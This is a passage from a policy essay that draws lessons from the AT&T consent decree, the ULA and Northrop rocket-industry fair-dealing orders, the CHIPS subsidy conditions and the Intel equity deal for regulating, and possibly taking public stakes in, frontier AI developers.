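The second duty was a line-of-business limit, a rule that confines a company to certain industries. Such rules are one form of the limits on integration that Zelikow and colleagues recall in the Hoover essay. AT&T could offer only communications services whose charges were subject to public regulation, apart from a few sidelines such as directory advertising. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell companies used in providing those services, and had three years to stop making anything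 else. The decree made an exception for the artificial larynx, a device that helps people who have lost their larynx to speak.

Work for the federal government was exempt from both limits. The Defense Department therefore kept the integrated company it wanted and could still hire it for any kind of work.

The decree changed AT&T's structure much less than the Justice Department had sought. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that AT&T would sell Westrex, a maker of film-sound equipment with sales of $16 million in 1955. AT&T kept Western Electric. The court reserved the power to make Western Electric sell telephone equipment to independent telephone companies at non-discriminatory prices, but the decree did not order it to do so. Regulators later imposed this kind of duty on rocket suppliers.

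### Counting the inventions that followed

Watzinger and colleagues identified 7,820 patents that the decree opened up, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. They treated all of them as free, a broader reading than the decree's text supports. They measured follow-on innovation, meaning later inventions that build on earlier ones, by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Inventors had to cite a patent they built on even if they paid nothing to use it.

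They focused on Bell patents published before 1949, because the lawsuit might have changed what Bell patented afterwards. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 other owners' patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They assumed that without the decree both groups would have continued to be cited at the same rate, as they were from 1949 to 1954.

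From 1955 to 1960 other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 implied by the matched patents. This increase, the study's main result, amounts to 568 extra citations for the Bell patents published before 1949, or about 940 if the same rate held for all 7,820 Bell patents. Citations from small, recently established companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those from everyone else rose by 6%, too little to rule out chance. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to swap licences, and small companies had few patents to offer.

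Watzinger and colleagues checked whether Bell just happened to own patents in fields that were about to flourish anyway. They looked at citations of Bell's patents by General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph, which already had patent agreements with Bell and gained little from the decree. Citations by these companies did not increase. This is good evidence that the licensing terms mattered, though large companies might have missed a new field that small ones were quick to enter.

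The increase began in 1955, the year before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues explain that AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, and that the *New York Times* reported on the negotiations in May 1955. Bell's conduct supports their explanation, because from early 1955 its pending patents issued more slowly than those of other companies, as they would if Bell were holding them back until after the decree, when it could charge for them. Any duty that covers only what a company owns on a certain date gives the company a reason to delay in this way.

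### Why telephone equipment was different

About 58% of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications, in products such as audio equipment, measuring instruments and cars. Companies in those industries could use the patents to make products for customers outside Bell. Telephone equipment makers could use the patents too, but the main buyers of their products were Bell's operating companies, which bought from Western Electric. Equipment makers could not easily sell to subscribers either. A telephone company tariff reproduced in History of Computer Communications forbade subscribers to attach any equipment that the company had not supplied.

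Watzinger and colleagues found that almost all the extra citations were outside telecommunications, and concluded that licensing without structural change does not end foreclosure. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the version published three years later, again reports a lasting increase only outside the sector.

The 2017 estimates are less clear-cut than this conclusion. For small, young companies and inventors, they show 0.011 extra citations a year per Bell patent from outside communications and 0.003 from within it. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but far fewer citations came from communications to begin with. Both figures are increases of roughly a third over the level expected from the matched patents. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that free patents helped in other industries than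 that they failed in telephones. The case for failure in telephones rests more on who the customers were.

### What the study can and cannot establish

The matching supports a causal claim about citations to Bell patents, though patent examiners added some of those citations. It is weaker evidence of how many useful products reached the public or what they cost. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra inventions at $5.7 billion in present-day dollars, which they call an upper bound because it assumes that none of them would have existed without the licences.

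The longer-run estimate is harder to interpret. Patent applications grew about 25% more in narrow technology categories that contained an affected Bell patent than in similar categories without one. But the gap started to widen in 1953, before AT&T had proposed any licensing terms, so something else may have contributed, such as Bell's decision to license the transistor in 1952.

The study also cannot separate the effects of the decree's two duties. An entrepreneur who built on a Bell patent in 1957 had a free licence and knew that Bell could not enter the same market. Investors may have valued the protection from competition as much as the licence, so a government that copied only the licensing duty might not see the same 17% increase.

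### The House inquiry and the break-up

A House antitrust subcommittee chaired by Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat, held hearings on the Justice Department's use of consent decrees (House Committee on the Judiciary, *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice*, 1958). Its 1959 report called the AT&T decree "devoid of merit" because AT&T still owned Western Electric and bought exclusively from it. The subcommittee blamed the Defense Department's lobbying and the attorney general's unwillingness to pursue the case.

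Stanley Barnes, who signed the decree for the government, had dismissed compulsory licensing in 1954 as "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was too far ahead for competitors to catch up. He later defended the settlement, arguing that confining Bell to a regulated industry would prevent excessive prices and the exclusion of other suppliers.

The subcommittee was right about telephone equipment. It also said that the patent duty would help only in fields unrelated to Bell's telephone business, "and nothing more", which was a fair prediction of where the benefits would fall but underrated them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, later credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry to start.

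The decree confined AT&T to regulated business, a limit that became harder to apply as computers and telephones converged. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, decided that the company should sell telephones and data services through a separate subsidiary, without regulated prices. The Justice Department objected that these sales would fall outside the business the decree allowed. AT&T now risked breaking the decree by obeying the commission, because the decree's limit depended on how regulators treated the industry, and that had changed since 1956. Biunno ruled in September 1981 that the decree allowed the sales, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph*.

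By then the Justice Department was pursuing a second suit, filed in 1974, over much the same conduct. The Defense Department intervened again, but this time the case ended in a break-up. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies in 1984. The local companies had been captive customers of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. AT&T kept Western Electric, which the government had originally wanted it to give up, and won the right to enter the computer business.

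Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19% after the break-up, and that companies unrelated to Bell accounted for the growth. Bell's successor companies patented less, but Watzinger and Schnitzer found no fall in their number of top inventions. This is some evidence against Wilson's fear that separation would ruin Bell's research, though a break-up in the 1950s, during the missile race, might have gone differently.

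### Keeping an essential firm whole

The 1956 settlement shows that a government can open other markets to an essential firm's inventions without dismantling the firm. The Defense Department needed Bell's laboratories and factories, but had no need for Bell to withhold its patents from makers of audio equipment. The duty to license those patents also did little visible damage to Bell's research. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and Bell patented only slightly less than Watzinger and colleagues projected from the growth of other companies.

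But AT&T could afford the duties more easily than a frontier developer could. Regulators set its telephone rates to give it a return on its investment, whatever happened in other industries. A frontier developer has no such protected market and uses its commercial income to pay for the next model. Barring it from selling applications could weaken the capability the government wanted to preserve.

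The settlement also left Bell's core market almost as closed as before. A developer that sells a coding assistant and supplies the model behind its competitors' assistants is in a position more like Bell's in telephones than Bell's in cars. Its competitors need fair access to the model and to customers, which a right to use the developer's patents would not give them.

### Why a patent licence is not like access to a model

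Bell could license a patent to a thousand companies without using any of its factory capacity, although it lost royalties and perhaps some sales. An AI model uses chips and electricity for every answer, so a developer obliged to serve all applicants might have to ration computing power or build more. Royalty-free licensing made sense for old patents, but a developer required to provide a running model for free would be paying for its competitors' computing.

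A Bell licensee also became independent, because it ran its own factory and its licence lasted until the patents expired unless it chose a shorter term. A company that uses a model over the internet continues to depend on the developer, which can raise the price, slow the service, or change or withdraw the model, and may be able to see how the customer uses it. A duty to provide access therefore has to cover continuing service.

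The closest equivalent to a Bell licence would be an open-weight model. It would give customers much of a patent licensee's independence, but the developer could no longer cut off a customer who used the model for an attack. Customers would also need practical knowledge to improve the model. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that transistor technology spread much faster after 1952, when AT&T began licensing the patents and holding symposia to teach other inventors, and that the licences and the symposia each played an important part.

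Models also lose their value much faster than patents did. An American patent then lasted 17 years, so a free licence to an existing invention could support a business for a decade. Open-weight models are on average about four months behind the best closed ones, so a duty covering only a developer's existing models would soon be worth little. The developer's customers would need terms for the next model, agreed before its release.

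## Rocket suppliers kept in business on condition of fair dealing

The 1956 decree left AT&T's equipment business closed to rivals. Two later settlements in the American rocket industry were meant to keep a supplier's core business open to rivals by requiring it to serve them on equal terms. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let Boeing and Lockheed Martin merge their government launch businesses into a monopoly, United Launch Alliance (ULA). In 2018 it let Northrop Grumman, which builds missiles, buy one of the country's two makers of solid rocket motors. Both times the companies accepted a duty not to discriminate, and the Defense Department appointed an official to monitor them.

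### Why the Pentagon accepted a monopoly

Only Boeing's Delta rockets and Lockheed's Atlas could put the heavier military satellites into orbit. The commercial launch market had collapsed, leaving the two companies to share a few government launches. The government could not drop either company, because a presidential policy of "assured access to space" required it to keep two families of rockets until it could safely rely on one. After a failure, engineers may ground every rocket of the same design while they look for the cause. The Department of Defense (2006) told the FTC that this had taken from three to 23 months. With two designs, the military could move an urgent satellite to the other rocket.

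Boeing and Lockheed proposed to keep both rockets but build and launch them with one workforce. They promised savings of $100 million to $150 million a year, which the department judged too small to justify the loss of competition. It still supported the merger because crews that build and launch more rockets make fewer mistakes, and each company was launching so rarely that the department considered the risk of failure unacceptable. The department also described a faulty Delta battery. Engineers fixed it with a Lockheed design, but only after the two companies had spent more than two months settling the contract.

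The department's case was stronger on engineering than on dependence. Two designs protect the buyer from a flaw in one of them, but not from a single owner that raises prices or loses interest in improving. William Kovacic, one of the FTC commissioners who approved the merger, recalls in *Competition Policy Retrospective* that the FTC's staff would have urged the commissioners to block the deal if the Pentagon had not been in favour. The commissioners expected a judge to side with the Pentagon on national security, and knew that the Pentagon could get much the same result by holding a contest and keeping only the winner.

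ULA made 140 launches without a failure between the merger and July 2020, but it is unclear whether the merger was responsible. Tory Bruno, ULA's chief executive, said that the Atlas and Delta staffs "didn't really mix all that much" after the merger, and Kovacic thinks nobody can know whether the two companies would have done as well apart.

### What the 2007 order required

According to its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006), the FTC addressed only harms that the Pentagon considered unnecessary to the merger's security benefits, and did not try to restore competition between Boeing and Lockheed. The main harm concerned satellites, which both parent companies built. The government would regulate ULA's launch prices but not satellite prices, so the parents could gain by using their control of launches to win satellite contracts. A rival such as Northrop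 needed a launch company's engineers to help fit its satellite to the rocket. Before the merger, Northrop could go to Lockheed if Boeing was unhelpful.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) made ULA support every satellite maker's bid on equal terms. The duty covered schedule, quality, staffing, design and risk as well as price. ULA had to set up a separate team for each satellite maker, and the teams could not share confidential information. Boeing and Lockheed had a matching duty towards new launch companies when the government asked them to supply a satellite and its launch together. In those cases, they needed approval for their selection criteria and further approval before choosing ULA.

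ULA could turn a satellite maker away only if the maker lacked the technical or financial ability to supply a satellite, or if ULA could not handle the number of requests. It needed permission in either case. A duty on AI developers modelled on the duties of common carriers would need a similar list of reasons for refusal.

A firewall is a rule that keeps a customer's confidential information from the supplier's competing division. ULA's firewall included separate premises, computer networks and staff badges. The parents' engineers could still see a rival's data if ULA needed their technical help, but then could not work on a competing bid for at least a year. The firewall covered only information that the owner had marked as confidential, and it ended after seven years.

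### What it took to monitor

The defense secretary appointed a compliance officer, who had to be a government employee. This officer could interview staff at three days' notice, copy documents, inspect equipment and investigate complaints. ULA could not sign an agreement to work with a satellite maker until the officer had approved it. If the officer objected, the Air Force secretary made the final decision. The officer and the secretary each had ten business days, so approval might take about a month.

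This system could catch an unfair contract before a rival lost business, whereas a court would usually consider it afterwards. It was also cheap. The order capped the officer's professional staff at ten unless the Air Force secretary allowed more. The companies paid for outside monitors and could not pass that cost on to the Pentagon, although taxpayers still covered government salaries. At an assumed $300,000 each, ten monitors would have cost $3 million a year, a small fraction of the price of a single launch.

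Quality was harder to police than price or delay. An officer can compare two customers' delivery dates, or count the engineers assigned to each, but may not be able to tell whether ULA's engineers gave their best ideas to a parent company. The order also let ULA and one satellite maker invest together in a new technology without sharing the results with others. That gave companies a reason to invest, but it meant Boeing and Lockheed could lawfully get a better fit between satellite and rocket than Northrop could.

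Enforcement also depended heavily on the Air Force, ULA's customer. If the officer found discrimination and ULA didn't adequately correct it, the Air Force secretary decided what ULA had to do. The Air Force understood rockets better than the FTC did, but it needed ULA to keep launching its satellites. The FTC could still inspect the companies itself and seek civil penalties, so rivals could also take their complaints there.

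### Payments for readiness

The Pentagon paid ULA for launches and, under a separate launch capability contract, for being ready to launch. The capability contract covered costs such as maintenance and launch sites, and helped keep both rocket families available when there were few launches. It continued an arrangement from before the merger, when the Pentagon covered the two companies' fixed costs.

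Elon Musk, the founder of the competing rocket company SpaceX, put the yearly cost at more than $1 billion and told a Senate committee that the government would owe this even if ULA launched nothing. He had an obvious interest in the argument, but the contracts were about that size. In September 2015 ULA won an $882 million contract for launch capability and related work, according to Fortune (2015). The Air Force was then budgeting for about six launches a year, so if the contract covered one year, it added around $147 million to the cost of each launch.

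Paying for readiness makes sense if the country might urgently need a rocket, but it makes prices hard to compare. A company whose fixed costs the government covers can quote a low price for an extra launch, while a newcomer has to recover all its costs from customers. In *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006), SpaceX asked the FTC to make ULA repay the subsidy whenever it sold launches to anyone other than the Air Force. It also wanted the government to stop reserving future launches for Boeing and Lockheed, as it had already done for launches up to 2011. The FTC (2007) replied that these proposals were unlikely to make up for the lost competition between Boeing and Lockheed.

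The Pentagon recovered some of the money through its contracts. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that a new contract had roughly tripled what ULA repaid for each launch it sold to another customer. But about 75% of the costs in the contract's cost-reimbursement items were still not split between individual launches, according to SpaceNews. If the Pentagon could not work out what one launch cost, a monitor would struggle to tell whether ULA's price to a rival was fair.

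More disclosure could also hurt newcomers. The GAO warned that requiring all bidders to use ULA's contract structure, under which the government reimbursed part of the company's costs, might burden new entrants. If the Pentagon bought launches at a fixed price, as a commercial customer would, it could know less about its suppliers' costs. But it had less need for detailed accounts once a second company could compete with its sole supplier.

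### SpaceX breaks the monopoly

SpaceX had not yet reached orbit when the FTC approved the merger, and the FTC doubted that a new company could restore competition soon. According to Kovacic, Pentagon and NASA officials orally assured the commissioners that they would try to help new launch companies. The order did not include these assurances. NASA nevertheless gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

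Military work took much longer. In December 2013 the Pentagon committed to buying 35 rocket cores from ULA over five years. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over this kind of bulk purchase, and dropped the case after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, as Defense Daily's *Air Force, SpaceX Settle EELV Lawsuit* reports. The FTC's order could not have prevented the dispute, because it bound ULA and its parent companies but not the government. Imposing duties on a supplier therefore does little for a newcomer if the main customer has already committed to buying from someone else.

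SpaceX also had to prove that its Falcon 9 rocket was safe enough for military satellites. The Air Force certified it in May 2015 after a two-year review that involved 150 people and cost the Air Force more than $60 million, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. Air Force certifies SpaceX for national security launches*. In April 2016 SpaceX won its first competitively awarded military launch contract, for $83 million. The Air Force said this was about 40% below its estimate for earlier launches (Fortune, 2016). That implies an earlier estimate of about $138 million, so the saving of about $55 million on one launch nearly covered the cost of certification.

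ULA did not bid in that contest, so its later prices are better evidence of what it would charge under pressure. By 2017 ULA had cut the price of its main Atlas rocket by about a third, though the rocket's basic price in 2018 was still $109 million, compared with $61 million for a Falcon 9. In August 2020 the military chose both companies for the next five years, with first orders of $337 million for ULA and $316 million for SpaceX. The military again had two independent suppliers and could move work between them if one performed badly.

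The FTC's order probably contributed little to this outcome. Its protection for new launch companies applied only when Boeing or Lockheed chose the rocket, which the government seldom asked them to do. SpaceX needed business while it was still unproven, and NASA provided it. Kovacic, who acknowledges he is not neutral, considers the spoken assurances part of the reason the merger turned out well. A government making a similar bargain could put such assurances in writing, along with a budget for testing a second supplier and a date for the first open competition.

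### Northrop Grumman and the missile makers

Northrop had been one of the rivals the ULA order was meant to protect. In 2018 it agreed to a similar order so it could buy the motor maker Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion. The FTC (2018) counted Northrop among four companies able to supply missile systems to the government. Only Orbital and Aerojet Rocketdyne made the solid rocket motors those missiles used. The FTC feared that Northrop would withhold Orbital's motors from rival missile makers or charge them more.

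Northrop had to go on supplying its rivals on non-discriminatory terms. The duty covered price, schedule and quality, and extended to the staff, data and technology behind the motors, according to Inside Defense's *FTC to require Northrop to take additional steps on solid-rocket motors*. A firewall separated the motor business from the rest of the company. The order was to last 20 years, twice as long as ULA's, and like ULA's it provided for a compliance officer from the Defense Department. The Department of Defense (2024) published a notice that December inviting interested parties to request meetings with the officer or the monitoring team. A rival could therefore raise a problem without going to court, but the department had to keep a monitoring team for many years after the merger.

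The order soon faced a difficult test. Northrop and Boeing were competing to build a new intercontinental ballistic missile, and both motor makers were due to supply both companies. In July 2019 Boeing said it would not bid under the existing terms, arguing that owning Orbital gave Northrop an unfair advantage, including on cost. Later that year Northrop disclosed that the FTC was investigating whether it was complying with the order. Only Northrop bid, and the Air Force awarded it a contract worth $13.3 billion in September 2020. Boeing's complaint and the FTC's decision to investigate do not prove that Northrop broke the order.

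Boeing could have been at a disadvantage even if Northrop obeyed every term. Suppose a motor costs Northrop $80 to make, and Northrop charges both Boeing and its own missile division $100 for it. Boeing has to pay the full $100, but when the missile division pays, the extra $20 stays inside Northrop. Northrop can therefore bid $20 less for the missile and still cover its costs. To remove that advantage, an order would have to regulate the motor's price or separate the two businesses.

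Timing is another weakness. A missile maker that receives technical data late may have to submit a worse design, and a later correction does not restore the lost months. Advance approval of supply agreements, as in the ULA order, helps, but a supplier can also cause delay by negotiating slowly. A deadline for offering terms, with temporary terms if the two sides cannot agree, would protect a bidder better than an investigation after the contest.

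### The FTC refuses a second motor merger

The FTC sued in January 2022 to block Lockheed's $4.4 billion purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, and Lockheed abandoned the deal the next month. Northrop already owned Orbital, so the sale would have left both established motor makers owned by missile companies. In 2018 a missile maker unhappy with Northrop's terms could still threaten to buy from Aerojet, which was independent. If Lockheed had bought Aerojet, Boeing or Raytheon would have had to buy motors from a direct competitor whichever supplier they chose, with only a monitor to protect them. L3Harris, a defence electronics company that competed much less with the missile makers, bought Aerojet in 2023.

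In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would invest $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket-motor business, through securities that would convert into shares when the business went public. The money could expand the supply of motors that missile makers urgently need, but the investment also gives the Pentagon a conflict of interest. The Pentagon buys missiles that use motors from both L3Harris and Northrop, and it appoints the officer who monitors Northrop, yet it stands to gain if L3Harris wins more business. A start-up trying to sell its first motors would have to persuade a customer with a financial interest in an established competitor.

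## Chip subsidies, the Intel stake and proposed public stakes in AI developers

The L3Harris investment had a larger precedent. In August 2025 the US government became a shareholder in the chip maker Intel by converting promised subsidies into shares. The subsidies came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed to expand chip manufacturing in the United States. They carried a long list of conditions, most of which the conversion removed. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI developers.

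### Conditions on the chip subsidies

The Commerce Department runs the subsidy programme through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CHIPS Incentives Program*, NIST's call for applications from chip makers, lists up to $38.22 billion for grants and similar payments and up to $75 billion for loans and loan guarantees. NIST expected most grants to cover 5% to 15% of a factory's capital cost. Applicants had to show how the money would lead to investment that would not otherwise happen. Support on that scale gives officials much more bargaining power than the Pentagon's AI contracts do.

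For ten years after an award, the company may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with limited exceptions. The Department of Commerce defined a material expansion as adding cleanrooms or other physical space that increases a plant's capacity by more than 5%. Officials can check floor space more easily than they can judge a company's intentions. A related rule forbids joint research and technology licensing with organisations tied to those countries if officials have warned the company that the technology raises security concerns.

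Recipients may not spend CHIPS money on dividends or on buying back their own shares. This rule is easy to satisfy, because a company that receives $1 billion for a factory it had partly budgeted for can spend the grant on the factory and its own money on a buyback. NIST therefore also invited applicants to pledge not to buy back any shares for five years. The pledge was voluntary, but officials considered promises to reinvest when comparing applications.

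Any company asking for more than $150 million in direct funding had to submit a plan for giving its factory and construction workers access to child care, through a centre near the site, an agreement with existing providers or a subsidy. NIST argued that child care would bring more people, especially women on low incomes, into an industry short of workers.

If a factory earned far more than forecast, companies above the same $150 million threshold also had to give the government part of the excess, up to 75% of the grant.

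A company that expands in China or shares forbidden technology may have to repay its whole award with interest, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. If a company misses its construction deadlines, officials recover the award in stages, though they can waive repayment if the delay was beyond the company's control. NIST could also hold back payments, because it tied them to project milestones. The threat of repayment keeps the limit on expansion in China effective for the full ten years, even after the last instalment has been paid.

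None of these conditions protects the businesses that buy chips. NIST came close when it suggested that manufacturers reserve capacity for small businesses and universities, at market rates or below, for "shuttle runs", in which several designers share a wafer to make small test batches. Governments could similarly require a subsidised data centre to reserve some computing power for small companies, a condition that would be simpler to check than a general duty of fair treatment.

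### A profit-sharing example

Suppose a company receives a $1 billion grant after forecasting that its factory will generate $10 billion in cash over its life. The company and the Commerce Department agree that the government will take 20% of any cash above a $12 billion threshold. The 20% is an assumption, since the real percentage varied by award.

| Cash the factory generates | Amount above the threshold | 20% of that amount | What the company pays |
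|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | None | None | Nothing |
| $14 billion | $2 billion | $400 million | $400 million |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | $750 million, because of the cap |

The company keeps at least $250 million of the grant however well the factory does, and all of it if the factory does badly.

NIST used the same forecasts to decide how large a grant each factory needed. A company could get a bigger grant by understating its prospects, but it would then be more likely to pass the threshold and have to pay some of the money back. Profit sharing was therefore a sensible way to correct an overgenerous subsidy, but it did not affect how the company treated its workers or customers.

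Politicians disagreed about these conditions from the start. In 2023 FBC News quoted Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, as saying there was "no downside" for companies because they would share profits only if they did exceedingly well. Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the House science committee, replied that the child care and profit-sharing rules went beyond what Congress had authorised. The notice cites the statute for the limits on China, joint research and buybacks, but not for those two rules, which depended on the Commerce Department's continued support.

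### How Intel's subsidies became shares

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 25 August, sets out the deal. The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion, with $5.695 billion from Intel's CHIPS award and $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for national security. Intel had been due to receive both sums as grants, but now had to issue up to 433.3 million shares in return, about 9.9% of the company, at an average price of about $20.47. This was below the market price, so the deal reduced the value of other investors' holdings.

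Intel issued 274.6 million of the shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until Intel receives the Secure Enclave payments. If Intel never receives some of that money, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them, and Intel cancels the rest.

The government also received five-year warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%.

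The government got no board seat, as Wccftech reported, and it must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It may vote freely if a proposal would break the agreement, stop Intel from complying with it, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. These exceptions protect the deal but don't give officials a say in Intel's prices, investment plans or treatment of staff.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August describes what happened to the conditions on the original award.

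| Condition on Intel's award | After the conversion |
|---|---|
| Intel must reach project milestones before it is paid | Removed |
| Intel must share cash flow above a threshold | Removed |
| Intel must follow set workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| No award money for dividends or buybacks | Kept |
| Limits on expansion in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
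| Limits on selling control of the company to certain foreign buyers | Kept |

The workforce policies presumably included child care, which NIST had listed under that heading. Commerce officials had introduced the profit-sharing and child care rules themselves, so they could drop them. Congress wrote most of the surviving conditions into the law, but Intel does not list the law's construction deadlines among the requirements that continue.

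The government may have given up less than it appears from the table. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, so the milestones had partly served their purpose. The profit share was capped, but there is no limit on how much the stock can gain. Each $10 rise in Intel's share price adds about $4.3 billion to the full holding's value.

Other chip makers could refuse more easily. Wccftech reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, had threatened to give up its $6.6 billion award if the government tried to turn it into shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then indicated that the administration would look to smaller companies instead. Frontier developers with plenty of private capital could refuse too. For smaller recipients, equity is becoming an ordinary condition. The law firm Covington (2025) warned applicants for a later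 round of chip research funding that the Commerce Department might expect shares in the projects it selected.

### A share of profits is not a duty

A shareholder gains when profits rise, however the company earns them. Suppose Intel's foundry business began charging small chip designers much more than large ones, and profits rose as a result. The government's shares would gain value, and its voting agreement would give it no way to object. The government would need a separate duty in a contract or law to stop Intel from treating small customers badly.

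The warrants are a partial exception, because they make it expensive for Intel's shareholders if the company sells control of its foundry business. If Intel shares traded at $50 when that happened, the government could buy 240.5 million shares at $20, a gain of about $7.2 billion at the expense of other shareholders. Intel may still sell, but its investors have a strong reason to object.

A government could take the same kind of warrants in a frontier developer, which it could exercise only if the developer broke a non-discrimination duty. This would be harder to operate than the Intel version, because whether a developer treated a competitor fairly is often disputed, while anyone can check whether Intel owns 51% of a business. The government would also profit from a finding that the developer had broken its duty, so a court or an independent arbitrator would have to decide.

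Governments can also acquire control without a share of profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the federal government demanded a "golden share". According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, this share carries no ordinary equity but lets the government veto decisions such as plant closures. For an official who wants to influence conduct, it is a better model than the Intel deal, though a veto can only block a developer's actions and cannot make it serve a customer well.

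### Proposals for AI developers

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) lists the fund among several broad ideas, including a four-day working week. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth from AI. In Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the argument for such a fund is that more income will go to the owners of machines as human labour becomes less valuable. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a short introduction to the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

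A more specific version emerged in July. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading American developers to contribute 5% each. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* names the other companies as Anthropic, Google and Meta, and adds that Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025.

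At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the stake worth about $70 billion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is roughly $125 each at the lower valuation and $206 at the higher one. If the fund paid out 4% of its value every year, each person would receive about $5 to $8 a year. Adding stakes in Google and Meta would increase the payment considerably, but paying each person $1,000 a year at that rate would require a fund of $8.5 trillion.

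Sanders wants to go much further than Altman's 5%. OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* describes his plan as a 50% stock tax. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the March valuation. A stake that large could also bring control, though not at Anthropic unless the law also overrode the founders' special share.

Trump has talked about stakes several times without announcing a plan. In June he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies the government might invest in, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). He argued that the public would benefit and so would like AI better. When TIME asked him in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 1 October 2026).

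Anthropic seems to have stayed out of these talks. Tech Times reported in June that the company was "sitting it out". In July, Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Trump's remarks in October suggest he had not ruled one out.

Altman's offer reverses the exchange in the Hoover essay, because OpenAI would give the government shares without a stated price. OpenAI may have hoped for goodwill. The White House had recently asked it to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and Artvoice interpreted the offer as a request for the government to act as a partner instead of a regulator. If so, the public would receive money, and the company might face fewer obligations.

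### Would Congress have to act?

By late November 2026, no AI developer was known to have agreed to a government stake. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, an article about a possible investment in Nvidia, still described the 5% plan as something Altman had reportedly discussed.

The Financial Times reported that the plan would probably need an act of Congress. The government had acquired its stake in Intel without a new act, because Congress had already provided the money and officials changed only what the government received in return. But Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorised and cancel it.

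Congress has not given OpenAI or Anthropic a comparable subsidy that officials could convert into shares. A company might offer shares as a gift, but a fund that paid dividends to citizens would be spending public money, and the Constitution requires an appropriation for that. Sanders's plan would need legislation because only Congress can impose a federal tax. An administration might bypass Congress on a smaller scale by asking for shares in exchange for a loan or grant from an existing programme. This would be quicker, but the company and the public would face the same legal uncertainty as in the Intel deal.

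Creating the fund would require legislation, and Congress could write fair-dealing duties into that law so that the duties would not depend on an official's willingness to keep them.

### What the public would gain

The financial argument for public ownership is that AI may produce enormous profits that people without shares would otherwise miss out on. But the public already has a claim on those profits through taxation. On $100 of taxable profit, a company pays $21 in federal corporate tax. If it distributed the rest, a 5% shareholder would receive $3.95. Congress could instead raise about the same amount by increasing the tax rate by four percentage points.

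Shares have one advantage over a tax. A developer that spends all its income on computing has little or no profit to tax, but its shares can still rise because investors expect profits later. The public would benefit immediately. It would also bear the loss if the shares fell, which matters less when the company has donated them than when the government has paid for them.

Supporters also hope that ownership would give the public a say in how AI developers are run. The Intel deal is a poor precedent, because the government agreed to vote with the board. A fund that voted independently would have more influence, but a 5% stake would rarely decide a vote. The main benefit would probably be access to information, but a government can require companies to report without owning shares in them.

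### Owning a company and regulating it

The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares, enforces Intel's remaining CHIPS conditions and controls exports of advanced chips. If officials found that Intel had expanded improperly in China, they could demand repayment of billions of dollars, and the price of those shares might fall.

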